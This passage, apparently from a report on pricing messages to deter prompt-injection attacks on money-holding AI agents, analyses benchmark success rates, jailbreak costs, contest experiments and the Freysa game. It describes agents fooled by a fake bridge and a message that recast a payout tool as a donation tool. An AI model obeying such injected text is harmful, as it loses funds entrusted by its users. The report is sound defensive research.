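The second deposit covers breaches of the provider's rules, such as asking for help to build a weapon or trying to get round the model's safeguards. No calculation can prove such a breach, so the provider decides whether one has occurred. The provider can destroy this deposit but can't keep it, and each case goes on a public record so that outsiders can see how often deposits are destroyed.

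Burning removes the profit from false accusations, but it doesn't give the provider a reason to judge carefully, because a mistake costs it nothing directly. The public record is also a limited check, because outsiders can't tell whether a decision was fair unless they can read the message. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that paying whoever reports an offence might lead users to report themselves and recover the payment deposit before the provider had collected its fees.

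Crapis and Buterin's second deposit comes close to charging users for attempts to attack an AI agent, although it is meant to protect a model provider's rules rather than a wallet. To guard a wallet, each message awaiting a verdict would need its own deposit, because their original design lets users send several requests at once.

Somebody has to read the messages, whoever receives the money. A person who spends five minutes on each one at $30 an hour adds $2.50 to its cost, about eight times what false alarms cost an honest user in the first example. Operators will therefore want to use a language model as the judge, but an attacker can include a passage meant to persuade it that the message is harmless. If the judge and the agent are the same model, a message that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

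The wallet tests in *Proof-Gated Signing* show how hard this judgement can be. A fake bridge fooled both Claude models, and the study describes it as indistinguishable from a legitimate service at the level of intent. Checks that examine what a transaction would do are designed for such attacks, and a judge could use the same evidence when a check blocks a suspicious transfer proposed by an agent. But many failed attacks never lead to a proposed transfer, which leaves the judge with only the message as evidence.

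### When the operator puts up the stake

Some proposals require a stake from the agent's operator instead of its users. In Hua and colleagues' scheme, the company that provides an agent promises to follow certain rules, such as emailing only people on an approved list, and locks up money to back each promise. A user who thinks the agent has broken a promise posts a bond and files a claim. The company then has three days to give its records to an independent verifier. If the verifier finds a violation, or if the records are missing or altered, the user receives a fixed payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise the company keeps the bond.

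This gives the company a reason to make its agent safer, and it compensates users who are harmed. But the bond is a charge for making a claim, so a user can try to trick the agent as often as they like and post a bond only after an attempt has worked.

Hua and colleagues think an agent should keep its promises even under attack, so they accept that some users will trigger the payout deliberately. But the payout gives attackers another reason to attack. If the company promises to pay 0.1 ETH whenever its agent emails a stranger, someone who can talk the agent into sending such an email earns 0.1 ETH, even if the email itself is worthless to them.

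## Controlled tests: how often attacks succeed and what they cost

An operator needs an estimate of p to set a fee with the break-even rule. The most detailed public estimates come from AI developers, who test how often attackers fool their models and increasingly report results for repeated attempts as well as single ones.

### Success over repeated attempts

Developers publish these results in system cards, which describe a new model and how it was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, uses a benchmark of indirect prompt injections from Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI systems. In its 28 scenarios, an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through the screen, and comes across text written to make it leak private data, destroy files or send money. A single attempt against Opus 5 worked 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with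 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, gives results for a larger version of the benchmark with 37 scenarios.

| Model | Version of the benchmark | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
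| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 0.6% | 6.5% |

Attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer in the September test, succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time. Anthropic reported these comparisons between its own products and its competitors', although Gray Swan ran the September tests. Results from the two versions of the test aren't directly comparable, because the later one added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and allowed some requests to pass to an older Claude model, as they would in Anthropic's products.

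Few published results go beyond 15 attempts, but one covers Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack on the model had a 4.7% chance of success, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Rival models at the time had rates as high as 92%.

If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, ten would succeed 38% of the time and 100 would succeed 99% of the time. The real figures are lower because later attempts were less likely to work. Out of 1,000 attackers, 664 would still have failed after ten attempts and 370 after 100. If h is the average chance per attempt over the last 90, then

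(1 − h)^90 = 370/664

which gives h ≈ 0.65%. After ten failures, the next attempt was therefore only about a seventh as likely to work as the first. GPT-5.6 Sol shows a milder drop, from 3.1% on the first attempt to an average of about 1.4% on the next 14.

The success rate per attempt fell even more steeply for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, when it operated a computer through the screen. VentureBeat reports that the first attempt worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Attempts after the first therefore succeeded about 0.67% of the time on average. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts, so an operator can't apply the figure for one kind of work to another.

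### Why later attempts do worse

The average may fall because attackers run out of good ideas. It would also fall if some targets were much weaker than others, because attackers would break the weak ones early and leave mostly strong ones.

Results for Opus 5 support the second explanation. In July, Anthropic ran an automated attacker against the model in 14 computer-use scenarios, with 200 attempts in each. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%.

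An operator who relied only on the average would set the fee too low for the one weak agent and higher than necessary for the rest. If each agent guarded $50,000, the break-even fee based on the average would be about $270. The fee for the weak agent would have to be $3,750 to deter an attacker who knew it was weak.

An attacker who doesn't know which agents are weak is easier to discourage. Suppose they think there is a 1 in 14 chance that an agent is weak, with every attempt having a 7.5% chance of success, and that otherwise it can't be broken. Each failure makes them more pessimistic, as in the earlier example of learning from failure. They give up after eight failures at $150 per message, after 14 at $100 and after 44 at $10. If the agent is weak, they break it before giving up 46% of the time at $150, 66% at $100 and 97% at $10. A moderate fee therefore does little to protect a weak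 agent, whose owner needs protection most.

Even this no longer holds when attackers share information. Once one attacker has found the weak agent and told others, they can pay for attempts on that agent alone.

### What the rates imply for fees

The Opus 4.5 results cover enough attempts to show how different charges might have worked. If the asset is worth $50,000, the first attempt is worth $2,350 to an attacker on average. Attempts two to ten each succeed about 3.9% of the time on average and are worth about $1,970 each. Later attempts are worth about $325 each.

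The table assumes that p falls in exactly these steps and that the attacker stops as soon as the next message costs more than it is worth on average.

| Charge per message | Attempts before stopping | Breach probability |
|---|---|---|
| Flat $100 | 100 or more | 63% or more |
| Flat $500 | 10 | 34% |
| Flat $2,000 | 1 | 5% |
| Flat $2,500 | 0 | 0% |
| $10, rising 0.78% each time | 100 or more | 63% or more |
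| $10, rising 25% each time | 16 | 36% |
| $10, doubling each time | 8 | 28% |

The $325 fee would stop attackers who have already failed ten times, but a third of attackers would have succeeded by then. Doubling fees also work less well here than against the earlier attacker, who had a steady 1% chance per message and succeeded 6% of the time, because most of the risk comes in the first few messages, when the fee is still low.

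Real chances presumably fall gradually, so an attacker facing a $500 fee might continue a little past the tenth attempt. The calculation is more doubtful because it assumes that an attacker's chances match the benchmark average, that a success yields the whole $50,000, that nobody can practise elsewhere, and that the attacks are paid messages. The benchmarks mostly measure indirect injections, to which a message fee doesn't apply. Direct messages could succeed more or less often, depending on how much the agent trusts the people who write to it.

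For newer models, the same method gives much lower fees. Five attacks succeeded in the 7,124 benchmark runs against Fable 5.1, or about 0.07%, so the break-even fee for a $50,000 asset would be about $35. With so few successes, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about $11 to $82. A small business might conceivably charge $35 for a message that could move $50,000. Whether that fee would protect the money depends on how well the benchmark's attacks represent those of a determined thief.

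### Where the attacks come from

Gray Swan collects its attacks from public competitions where people write prompt injections against leading models. For the September benchmark, it removed duplicates and kept 1,804 attacks that worked well across several models.

This selection pushes the estimate both up and down. The attacks have already worked somewhere, so they are better than what a casual attacker would write. But Gray Swan chose them for working on many models, while a thief needs an attack that works on a particular agent. Anthropic notes that models in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark because people had tailored attacks to them, so it excludes those models from its comparisons. A real target would be in the same position as the excluded models if attackers could study it beforehand.

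A fixed set of attacks also can't adapt to earlier results. If an attack almost works, a person can reword it and try again, but the benchmark moves on to the next attack. The set also becomes outdated as developers train newer models to resist familiar attacks. Anthropic retired an earlier benchmark because its models had scored close to the maximum for several releases, and warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security.

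### Attackers that adapt

Anthropic uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, to test models against attackers that improve. Shade combines search, ideas from human experts, and reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attacks. Gray Swan trains it on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then runs it against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario.

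In 2026 Gray Swan built a stronger version, trained longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports results for both versions without its additional injection safeguards. The break-even fees are for an agent that guards $50,000.

| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Fee for older attacker | Fee for stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | $150 | $9,735 |
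| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | $1,340 | $45,465 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | $4,630 | $28,435 |

An operator who set a fee for Opus 5 based on the older attacker would have charged about $1,340. At that fee, the newer, stronger attacker would gain more than $44,000 per attempt on average. Opus 5 also looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but less safe against the newer one, so how models rank against past attacks may not reliably predict how they will rank against future ones.

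These rates probably overstate the danger from most real attackers. Shade trained on the test scenarios, and nobody interrupted it during its 200 attempts. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model, since a real attacker usually doesn't know the target that well and risks detection with each attempt. But someone attacking an agent whose code and instructions are public would be closer to Shade's position.

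Adding Anthropic's probes, programs that inspect incoming text before the model acts on it, cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 90.9% to 18.2% against Opus 5 and from 56.9% to 12.8% against Fable 5.1. With the probes, the break-even fee for Fable 5.1 falls to $6,400, which is still more than ordinary customers can afford. In an earlier browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that improved safeguards cut the success rate of an attacker that combined known techniques from 8.0% to 1.4%, while the previous safeguards cut it only to 7.6%.

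One safeguard can also weaken another. Fable 5.1 has a filter that sends some cybersecurity requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. With the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a breach. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the others, because the filter may have sent the more dangerous requests to Opus 4.8. When an operator sets a fee, p has to be the chance of fooling whichever model answers, and an attacker who can trigger the filter can influence which model that is.

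The filter may explain why Opus 5's rate against the older attacker rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. The September tests were the first to include handovers to the older model, which received 57% of Opus 5's requests. On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, handovers made almost no difference to Fable 5.1.

### The cost of finding a method

A success rate doesn't include what an attacker spent before the first attempt. Timm and colleagues' leaderboard, which the research organisation FAR.AI published in July 2026, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one method that works on many different requests. The estimate is about $58 for one model and about $278 for another.

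A method for extracting harmful information may not make a model send a payment, but even a small chance that it will can justify the cost. If the prize is $50,000 and messages are free, spending $278 pays off on average when the method has more than a 0.56% chance of working on the wallet agent. For the $58 method, the threshold is 0.12%.

The testers couldn't break two of the models, which shows only that a successful attack would have cost more than they spent or needed ideas they didn't have. An operator can reasonably prefer these two models, but has no basis for calculating a fee from them because the tests didn't establish how much a successful attack would cost.

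On the leaderboard, attacks built by experts also succeeded far more often than random variants. Against Grok 4.5, 385 of 500 expert-built variants succeeded (77%), compared with 63 of 1,000 random ones (6.3%). Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 231 of 500 expert-built variants succeeded (46%), compared with 18 of 1,000 random ones (1.8%).

If attempts were independent, about 34 random variants would match the chance of success of a single expert-built one against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about 23 would match it against Grok 4.5. When messages are free, a patient amateur can therefore make up for a lack of skill by sending a few dozen. A large enough fee removes that option. If the same rates applied to a wallet agent guarding $50,000, a random variant against the Gemini model would be worth $900 on average, so a $1,000 fee would make it unprofitable. An expert-built variant would be worth $23,100, so the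 same fee would deter amateurs but not experts, which is the selection effect. To deter experts as well, the operator would have to charge about 26 times the amateur's break-even fee of $900.

### Measures that count effort

Two attacks with the same success rate can take very different amounts of effort, so some evaluation methods from 2026 report effort as well as success.

Cost per success is the attacker's total spending divided by the number of successful attacks. Against Fable 5.1 with probes, the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 12.8% of attempts, or about one in eight, and the older version in 2.05%, or about one in 49. If each attempt took $1 of computation, a success would cost about $8 with the stronger version and $49 with the older one. A $100 fee per attempt would raise these costs to about $790 and $4,930. At either cost, an attack that gained $50,000 would still be very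 profitable.

This leaves out the cost of building the stronger attacker. Suppose that was $20,000. A thief who used it for one theft would spend nearly $21,000, while a thief who used it for 50 would spend $1,190 on each, with $400 going to development and $790 to attempts. The cost per success therefore depends on how many targets the attacker has, and a figure that excludes development applies to an attacker who got the tool for free.

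A shared query budget gives every attack method the same number of calls to the model, so that testers can compare how often each succeeds within that limit. Without one, methods that use many calls per attempt often look better than they are. Suppose one method succeeds in 60% of attempts but sends the model 100 messages to prepare each one, while another sends a single message with a 3% chance of success. The first method's success rate per attempt is 20 times as high. But 100 independent messages of the second kind have a 95% chance of at least one success, so the second method is better for an attacker limited to 100 messages.

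This measure is the most useful for setting a fee, because an operator who charges per message also charges for preparation. At $10 per message, the first method costs about $1,670 per success and the second about $330. *Helpful to a Fault* takes a similar approach by limiting strategies and turns.

Query budgets don't count the work an attacker does elsewhere. Compute-aware measures of risk include the computation behind an attack and track how the chance of success changes as the attacker uses more of it. If a test counted only messages, an attack would appear far more efficient once the attacker switched to practicing in private, even though the attacker had only moved the work to where the operator can't charge for it.

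A compute-aware estimate also goes out of date when computation gets cheaper. An attack that cost $1,000 last year might cost $200 now, and the operator would then have to revise the fee even if the agent, the asset and the known attacks had not changed.

The operator can't derive a single correct price from any of these measures. An attacker with many targets cares about the cost per success, while one with $500 to spend cares about the chance of succeeding before the money runs out. A useful test for a wallet agent would report the success rate at several budgets and list computation, fees and hours of expert work separately, since charging for attempts raises only the fees.

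### How skill varies between people

Automated attackers show what is possible, but how many people a fee would deter depends on how skill varies among those likely to try. Public competitions give some indication of this variation. In one 2025 contest, about a third of the players solved every challenge.

A third is far more than the five skilled attackers among about 1,000 casual ones in this report's earlier example. One possible reason is that people who enter hacking contests are more interested and practised than the public. Those who find the first challenge too hard may also leave before being counted as players, and the challenges may have been easier to beat than a well-defended wallet.

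A player who solves everything may still have a low chance of success per attempt. When retries are free, someone with a 2% chance per message has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 messages. A much better player, with a 30% chance per message, has a 97% chance of succeeding within ten. Both end up in the same group in the final results, but if the asset is worth $50,000, a fee of $1,500 per attempt would deter the first player and leave the second with an average gain of $13,500 per attempt.

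To allow predictions of a fee's effect, a contest organiser would need to publish how many messages each player sent before each success. These counts can't be worked out from the number of challenges each player solved, especially when so many players reach the maximum that scores no longer separate good players from very good ones. Contest results also don't measure willingness to pay. Some of the strongest players may compete for reputation and would never steal, while a weak player who misjudges the odds might keep paying longer than the break-even rule predicts.

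### When a check stops the transfer

All the success rates so far measure whether an attacker gets a model to do something, but an agent that guards money loses it only if the transfer then goes through. In the October 2026 wallet test in *Proof-Gated Signing*, both Claude models proposed deposits to a fake bridge, but outside checks blocked them.

These count as successful attacks if success is measured by what the models proposed, but as failures if it is measured by what left the wallet. A fee should be based on what leaves the wallet. Suppose an attacker fools the model 12.8% of the time, as the stronger Shade did against Fable 5.1 with probes, and an outside check misses one fraudulent transfer in 20. If the two failures are independent, the attacker gets the money in 0.64% of attempts, and the break-even fee for a $50,000 asset drops from $6,400 to $320.

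The wallet test is much too small to show that a check is this reliable. Both models fell for the same fake service, so the test amounts to little more than one case. Even if the two proposals counted as separate trials, a check that caught only 22% of fraudulent transfers would stop both one time in 20.

Anthropic's larger browser tests used a setting called auto mode, which combines the probes with a separate program that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic reports that 29 of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with auto mode. With no successes in 1,100 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.27%, which would put the break-even fee as high as $136. The attacks were also developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and were not adapted to the safeguards.

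An outside check needs the same kind of adaptive test as a model does. The attacker should know the check's rules and have many attempts to find a transfer that satisfies them. A list of approved recipients leaves such an attacker few options, because no wording can add a name to the list if the model can't edit it. The attacker has many more ways to fool a check that must judge whether an unfamiliar service is genuine.

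## Experiments and auction records: how people behave when every try costs money

The break-even fees worked out so far are based on the assumption that attackers refuse bets that lose money on average. Economists have tested this assumption by giving people money and letting them spend it on a chance at a prize. Many participants spend more than they can expect to win. Customers of some auction websites have done the same with their own money.

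### Spending in laboratory contests

In theory, the bidders in an all-pay auction together spend the value of the prize on average. Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006) ran such auctions with groups of four to twelve people. Average bids were well above the prediction at every group size, so the auctioneer made a profit. Overspending is less consistent when there are only two bidders.

Results for the Tullock contest, in which each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending, vary much more. *Endogenous entry in contests* (Morgan, Orzen and Sefton, 2010) collects figures from about a dozen earlier studies. Spending ranged from 68% to 356% of the predicted amount, and most studies found more than predicted. The highest figure comes from five-person contests in which the participants were predicted to spend a combined 80% of the prize but spent almost three times the prize.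 That experiment had few participants and only one round, so they had no chance to learn from a loss.

Experience usually reduces overspending without removing it. In one study, newcomers spent 47% more than predicted, and people who had taken part before spent 11% more than predicted. In another, spending was twice the prediction over 30 rounds and still 71% above it in the last ten.

In two of the studies, participants spent about 30% less than predicted. Both studies gave them less money than the prize was worth, so the predicted strategy meant risking about two-thirds of what they had. Morgan and colleagues warn that the studies differ in too many ways to attribute the lower spending to any single feature, but the results fit the earlier point that people with little cash may turn down even a favourable bet.

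Whether people overspend also depends on the rules of the contest. *Less fighting than expected* (Hörisch and Kirchkamp, 2007) compared all-pay auctions with wars of attrition, in which rivals pay for as long as they stay and the last one left wins. People overspent in the auctions but consistently underspent in the wars of attrition. An attacker who pays per message also decides repeatedly whether to stay, so such attackers may not overspend the way people do in sealed-bid contests.

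### When people can stay out

Attacking an agent is optional, so experiments with optional entry are a closer match. Morgan and colleagues put 102 students into groups of six for 50 rounds. In each round, every student received 100 points and chose between taking another 10 points for certain and entering a Tullock contest. The prize was 50 points in some groups and 200 in others. Students could see how many people had already entered, and afterwards they saw what everyone had spent.

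Theory predicts two entrants for the small prize and four for the large one. In the second half of the experiment, the small prize attracted too many people (2.5 on average) and the large prize too few (3.7). In those rounds, people who entered the small contest earned about 4% less on average than those who took the sure payment, while people who entered the large one earned about 8% more. Enjoyment of competing could explain the extra entrants for the small prize, and Morgan and colleagues mention an experiment in which people made an effort to win a prize worth nothing. Dislike of risk could explain why too few people entered for the large prize.

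People spent less with practice. When two people competed for the small prize, they spent 172% more than predicted in the first ten rounds and 41% more in the last ten. When four people competed for the large prize, the excess fell from 19% to 3%.

Spending varied widely around these averages, which matters to a defender because the heaviest spenders make the most attempts. People who overspent didn't learn to stay out, though Morgan and colleagues thought they might, which would have left a more uniform group. In the last ten rounds of the large contest, average spending was mostly at or below the prediction, yet the entrants together still spent more than the prize almost 20% of the time.

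Entry also depends on people's alternatives. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019), in *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry*, found that fewer people entered a contest when they could earn more for certain by staying out. An attacker with well-paid legal work, or an easier target, is likewise easier to deter.

### What entry fees select for

*Contests with entry fees* (Duffy, Matros and Valencia, 2023) describes overspending as common in contest experiments, citing a 2015 survey by Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta among other sources. In the paper's own experiment, 120 students competed in groups of two or three for a prize of 100 points, worth $10. Each student faced six different entry fees, and decided whether to enter and how much to bid without knowing who else had entered. The table shows the results for groups of three.

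| Entry fee | Predicted to enter | Entered | Predicted bid | Average bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 82% | 22 | 42 |
| 11 | 100% | 81% | 22 | 44 |
| 25 | 70% | 71% | 21 | 42 |
| 40 | 50% | 69% | 18 | 39 |
| 70 | 22% | 44% | 10 | 36 |
| 110 | 0% | 18% | 0 | 43 |

Higher fees kept people out, but far fewer than predicted, and those who paid hardly reduced their bids. Raising the fee from 0 to 70 cut total bidding by about half, compared with a predicted cut of about 90%. The organiser would have collected the most, 165 points, with a fee of 40. In theory, the best fee was 11 and would have raised about 100 points.

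Anyone who paid the fee of 110 points was certain to lose money, because the prize was only 100. Even so, 18% of the students in groups of three and 19% of those in pairs paid it. Those who paid in pairs then bid another 54 points on average, so a winner who bid that much still lost 64. The experimenters had given the students enough extra points to cover each fee, and only one of the six rounds counted towards their earnings. People may be more careful with their own money.

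Duffy and colleagues also asked the students how willing they were to take risks, and tested how reflective they were with four puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Students who described themselves as more willing to take risks were more likely to enter and bid more if they entered. Puzzle scores made no clear difference to who entered. But when the fee rose from 0 to 70, the 54 students who solved at least three puzzles lowered their bids by about 27 points, compared with 10 for the whole sample. By the paper's estimates, this brought their bids down to about 10 points in groups of two, which is the amount theory predicts.

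The experiment can't show whether fees attract skilled people or whether people are overconfident in their own ability, because a point bought the same chance for everyone. Hammond and colleagues (2019), whose experiment Duffy and colleagues summarise, gave players different abilities, known only to the players themselves, and added the entry fees to the prize. They compared no fee, the fee that should produce the most effort, and a fee three times as high. The middle fee brought in the most revenue, as theory predicts. This supports the earlier warning that a moderate fee can increase effort when it funds the prize.

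Past results give a good measure of professional darts players' skill before a match, although the players don't pay to enter each one. Brox and Goller used these results to study 4,776 matches, many of them drawn at random. As the gap in skill grew, the weaker player did worse but the stronger player did slightly better, whereas standard theory predicts that the stronger player will relax. Brox and Goller suggest that strong players may choke in close matches or dread losing to someone much weaker. If attackers behaved the same way, a fee that left only closely matched experts would make the best of them perform slightly worse. The comparison may not hold, though, because an attacker has to beat an agent and may not know that rivals exist.

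A direct test of the selection effect would measure people's skill at attacking an agent, then charge different groups different fees and record who pays. It would also need to ask people to estimate their chances of success before they pay, since an overconfident amateur and an expert may both consider a high fee worthwhile.

### From the dollar auction to penny auctions

In 1971, the economist Martin Shubik described a classroom game that shows how people can be drawn into overspending. A teacher auctions a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid. If the bids stand at 90 cents and $1, the lower bidder loses 90 cents by stopping but only 10 cents by bidding $1.10 and winning. The other bidder then faces the same choice, and the bids can climb far above a dollar.

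Penny auctions turned a similar game into a business. Each bid costs a nonrefundable fee, makes the bidder the leader and adds time to a clock. If the clock runs out before anyone else bids, the leader wins the item. The winner also pays the auction price, which starts at zero and in most auctions rises slightly with each bid.

Pay-per-bid auctions are the commercial format closest to paying per message for a prize. In both cases people pay for every try, can stop at any time and usually end up with nothing. But a bidder wins when rivals stop bidding, while an attacker has to get past the agent's defences. Bids also don't add to the item's value, as message fees would to a fee-funded prize.

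The break-even rule still applies to each bid. Suppose the item is worth $100, a bid costs 75 cents and the final price stays at zero. A bid breaks even if there is a 0.75% chance that nobody bids again. If every bid has that chance of being the last, an auction that receives at least one bid averages 133 bids, and the website collects $100. So theory predicts that the website makes no profit on average.

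*The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* (Augenblick, 2016) examines records of about 166,000 auctions that the website Swoopo held between 2005 and 2009. On average, bidders' combined payments were 51% more than the item was worth, which gave Swoopo an estimated $26 million over the cost of the goods. Swoopo lost money on slightly more than half of the auctions but made it back on the long ones. In more than 2,000 auctions the prize was cash, and revenue averaged 204% of its face value, so uncertainty about what the items were worth can't explain the overspending.

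### Money already spent

People commit the sunk-cost fallacy when they continue because of money they have already spent and can't recover. This could explain Swoopo's profits, but so could customers' enjoyment of winning or risk. Augenblick separated these explanations by examining when customers overspent. A taste for winning or risk should raise bidding from the start, while the sunk-cost fallacy should have little effect at first and a larger one as people spend more.

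In most types of auction, bidding began close to the break-even level and then moved away from it. Late in long auctions, people were paying 75 cents for a chance worth between 18 and 24 cents. To check whether the late bidders were just more reckless people, Augenblick also followed individuals across auctions. The more a person had already spent in an auction, the less likely they were to leave it, while spending in other recent auctions had little effect. *Learning through simultaneous play* (Gonçalves and Fonseca, 2016) found the same pattern in detailed bidding records. Augenblick's statistical model suggests that a liking for risk and the enjoyment of winning also played a part.

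Byers, Mitzenmacher and Zervas (2010) proposed another explanation, which Augenblick describes: bidders may underestimate how many rivals they have. In the $100 example, suppose each bid has 11 rivals who might follow it, but everyone thinks there are 10 and chooses how often to bid accordingly. The chance that nobody follows a bid is then about 0.46% instead of 0.75%, so each 75-cent bid is worth about 46 cents and the website collects about $163 on average. This mistake alone would make bids equally bad value throughout the auction, so it doesn't explain why they got worse. It could still matter for an agent if attackers underestimate how many others are after the same money.

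Practice helped here too. Swoopo's most experienced customers were almost unaffected by money they had already spent, and they made a small profit on average. Few customers gained that much experience. In the detailed records, the average customer took part in about seven auctions, and there was roughly one win for every seven customers.

### When a fee looks like permission

A charge may also change what people think they are allowed to do. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late pickups at those centres rose to about twice their earlier level and stayed high after the fine ended. One interpretation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into something they could buy.

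The sample was small, at ten centres. The fine was only about $3, so a much larger one might have worked. The fine may also have changed behaviour without affecting anyone's sense of guilt. Parents who had worried about a harsher response, such as losing their child's place, could have concluded that a few dollars was the worst that would happen, an explanation Gneezy and Rustichini also consider.

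A posted price for messages could encourage attacks by people who would otherwise have left an agent alone. Someone who thinks it wrong to trick an agent out of money may feel differently after paying $10 to try, especially if the operator advertises the fee as the price of an attempt. Others may take the fee as a sign that the operator won't call the police. A deposit that the sender loses for misconduct makes it clearer that attacks are forbidden. An operator who charges a fee can state that the fee pays for reading the message and gives no right to the assets. How the operator describes the charge wouldn't matter to a thief who already knows that the attack is wrong.

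### Attackers who overspend

If attackers behave like these students and shoppers, a fee will deter fewer of them than the break-even rule predicts. The harm depends on which attackers still pay. The agent in the earlier example guards $10,000 and faces 1,000 casual attackers and five skilled ones. A $10 fee should deter all the casual attackers, but suppose 18% of them pay anyway, the share that paid the hopeless fee in Duffy and colleagues' groups of three. The breach probability rises only from about 23% to 24%, because these attackers are so unlikely to succeed. Maximum fee income rises from $50 to $1,850, against an expected loss of $2,400. Attackers who overspend therefore add little risk but a lot of income, so an operator who wants revenue has a reason to encourage them.

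The sunk-cost fallacy is more dangerous when a flat fee relies on attackers becoming discouraged. In the earlier example of learning from failure, an attacker who paid $400 per attempt for a chance at $50,000 gave up after 21 failures. But if every dollar spent makes the prize seem a dollar more valuable, the attacker continues until the 43rd failure. The chance that they break the agent before giving up, if it can be broken, rises from 35% to 58%. Augenblick's rough estimate for Swoopo's customers was slightly more than a dollar of added value per dollar spent, though he warns that it may be too high.

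A steeply escalating fee largely avoids this problem. If the fee starts at $10 and doubles with each attempt, an attacker who has failed six times has spent $630. If the attacker adds that $630 to the value of the prize and has a 1% chance of success per attempt, the next attempt seems worth only about $6 more, while its fee is $320 higher than the last one.

Professional thieves probably resemble Swoopo's most experienced customers more than its average ones. They make the same decision many times, see the results and go out of business if they keep losing. The break-even rule is therefore the safer guide to their behavior, and an operator shouldn't count on fees from their mistakes to cover what they steal.

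Automation doesn't guarantee careful calculation. Swoopo offered a program that bid automatically within limits the customer set, and it placed about 62% of the bids in Augenblick's detailed records, yet customers as a group still overspent. Auctions that banned the program also showed the sunk-cost pattern, so the program didn't create it. An automated attacker whose owner keeps raising its budget after each failure will overspend just as a person would.

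## Deployed agents that charged people to attack them

Since 2024, several projects have given an AI agent control of money and charged the public to try to talk it into paying out. These games are the closest thing to a field test of charging attackers. But their operators wanted people to play, and the best-known games added most of the fees to the prize, which made the charge a much weaker deterrent.

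### The Freysa game

Freysa went online on 22 November 2024 with public instructions never to give its money away. The prize started at $3,000, according to SourcePulse's *agent*, a summary of the project's documentation. The fee for sending a message started at $10 and rose by 0.78% for all players with each message, up to a cap of $4,500, and 70% of each fee went into the prize. Starlog's *Freysa*, another summary of the documentation, describes a shared chat in which the model read at least ten earlier messages along with each new one. Players could therefore study other people's failed attempts without paying for them.

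The 482nd message won the player $47,316.05. It led the model to treat the tool that paid out the prize as one that accepted donations, and the model used it when the player offered a donation. In a blog post about the game, Card notes that the message combined tricks that had already worked on other models.

The last fee was $449.22 according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* and $444.36 according to Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, but the published rules imply about $420. The rules also imply a final prize of about $40,000, some $7,000 less than the winner received. Players paid in ETH, so a rise in its dollar price during the game may explain part of both gaps. The calculations below follow the published rules.

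A total of 195 people took part, sending about 2.5 messages each. There is no sign that the high fees near the end reduced interest. ForkLog's *AI Bot Challenge* recorded 183 players and 461 messages shortly before the game ended, when a message cost $379. Twelve new players therefore joined over the last 21 messages, or more than one for every two messages, compared with one for every 2.5 messages earlier in the game. These numbers are small, however, and press coverage was probably attracting people by then.

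The operators could lose very little, because almost all of the money that the agent failed to protect had come from its attackers. According to answers that Freysa's developers passed on to The Block in the agent's name, 15% of the fees went back to players and 15% went towards future rounds. The rules imply total fees of about $53,000, so the share for future rounds was about $7,900, more than twice the starting prize.

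### What the last player would have received

If nobody won, a one-hour timer would eventually end the game and the players would share the prize. Starlog and SourcePulse report that the timer would start at 1,500 attempts, while ForkLog reports that it would start at the 150th message. The later start is more likely because players sent only about three messages an hour on average. A timer that started at message 150 would probably have run out during a quiet night, unless the timer itself kept people playing.

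Starlog and ForkLog both report that the last sender would get 10% of the prize. Starlog adds that the timer ran for an hour after each message and that the other 90% would go to all players in proportion to the number of messages they had sent. Alea Research reports shares of 20% for the last sender and 90% for everyone else, which can't be right because they add up to 110%.

These rules would have given value even to a message that had no chance of fooling the model. If play had continued to message 1,500, the prize would have been about $2.65 million. A player could then have paid $4,500 for a chance at about $265,000, which is worth doing if there is at least a 1.7% chance that nobody else writes within the hour. The late game would have worked like a penny auction. Each message would also have earned about $1,600 when the prize was divided at the end.

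### Why the rising fee could not deter skilled players

Freysa's fee and prize rose together, so whether the fee could deter anyone depended on the ratio between them. Let P0 be the starting prize, c0 the first fee, r the rate at which fees rise and s the share that goes into the prize. When the next fee is f, players have already paid (f − c0)/r in total, so the prize is

P = P0 + s(f − c0)/r

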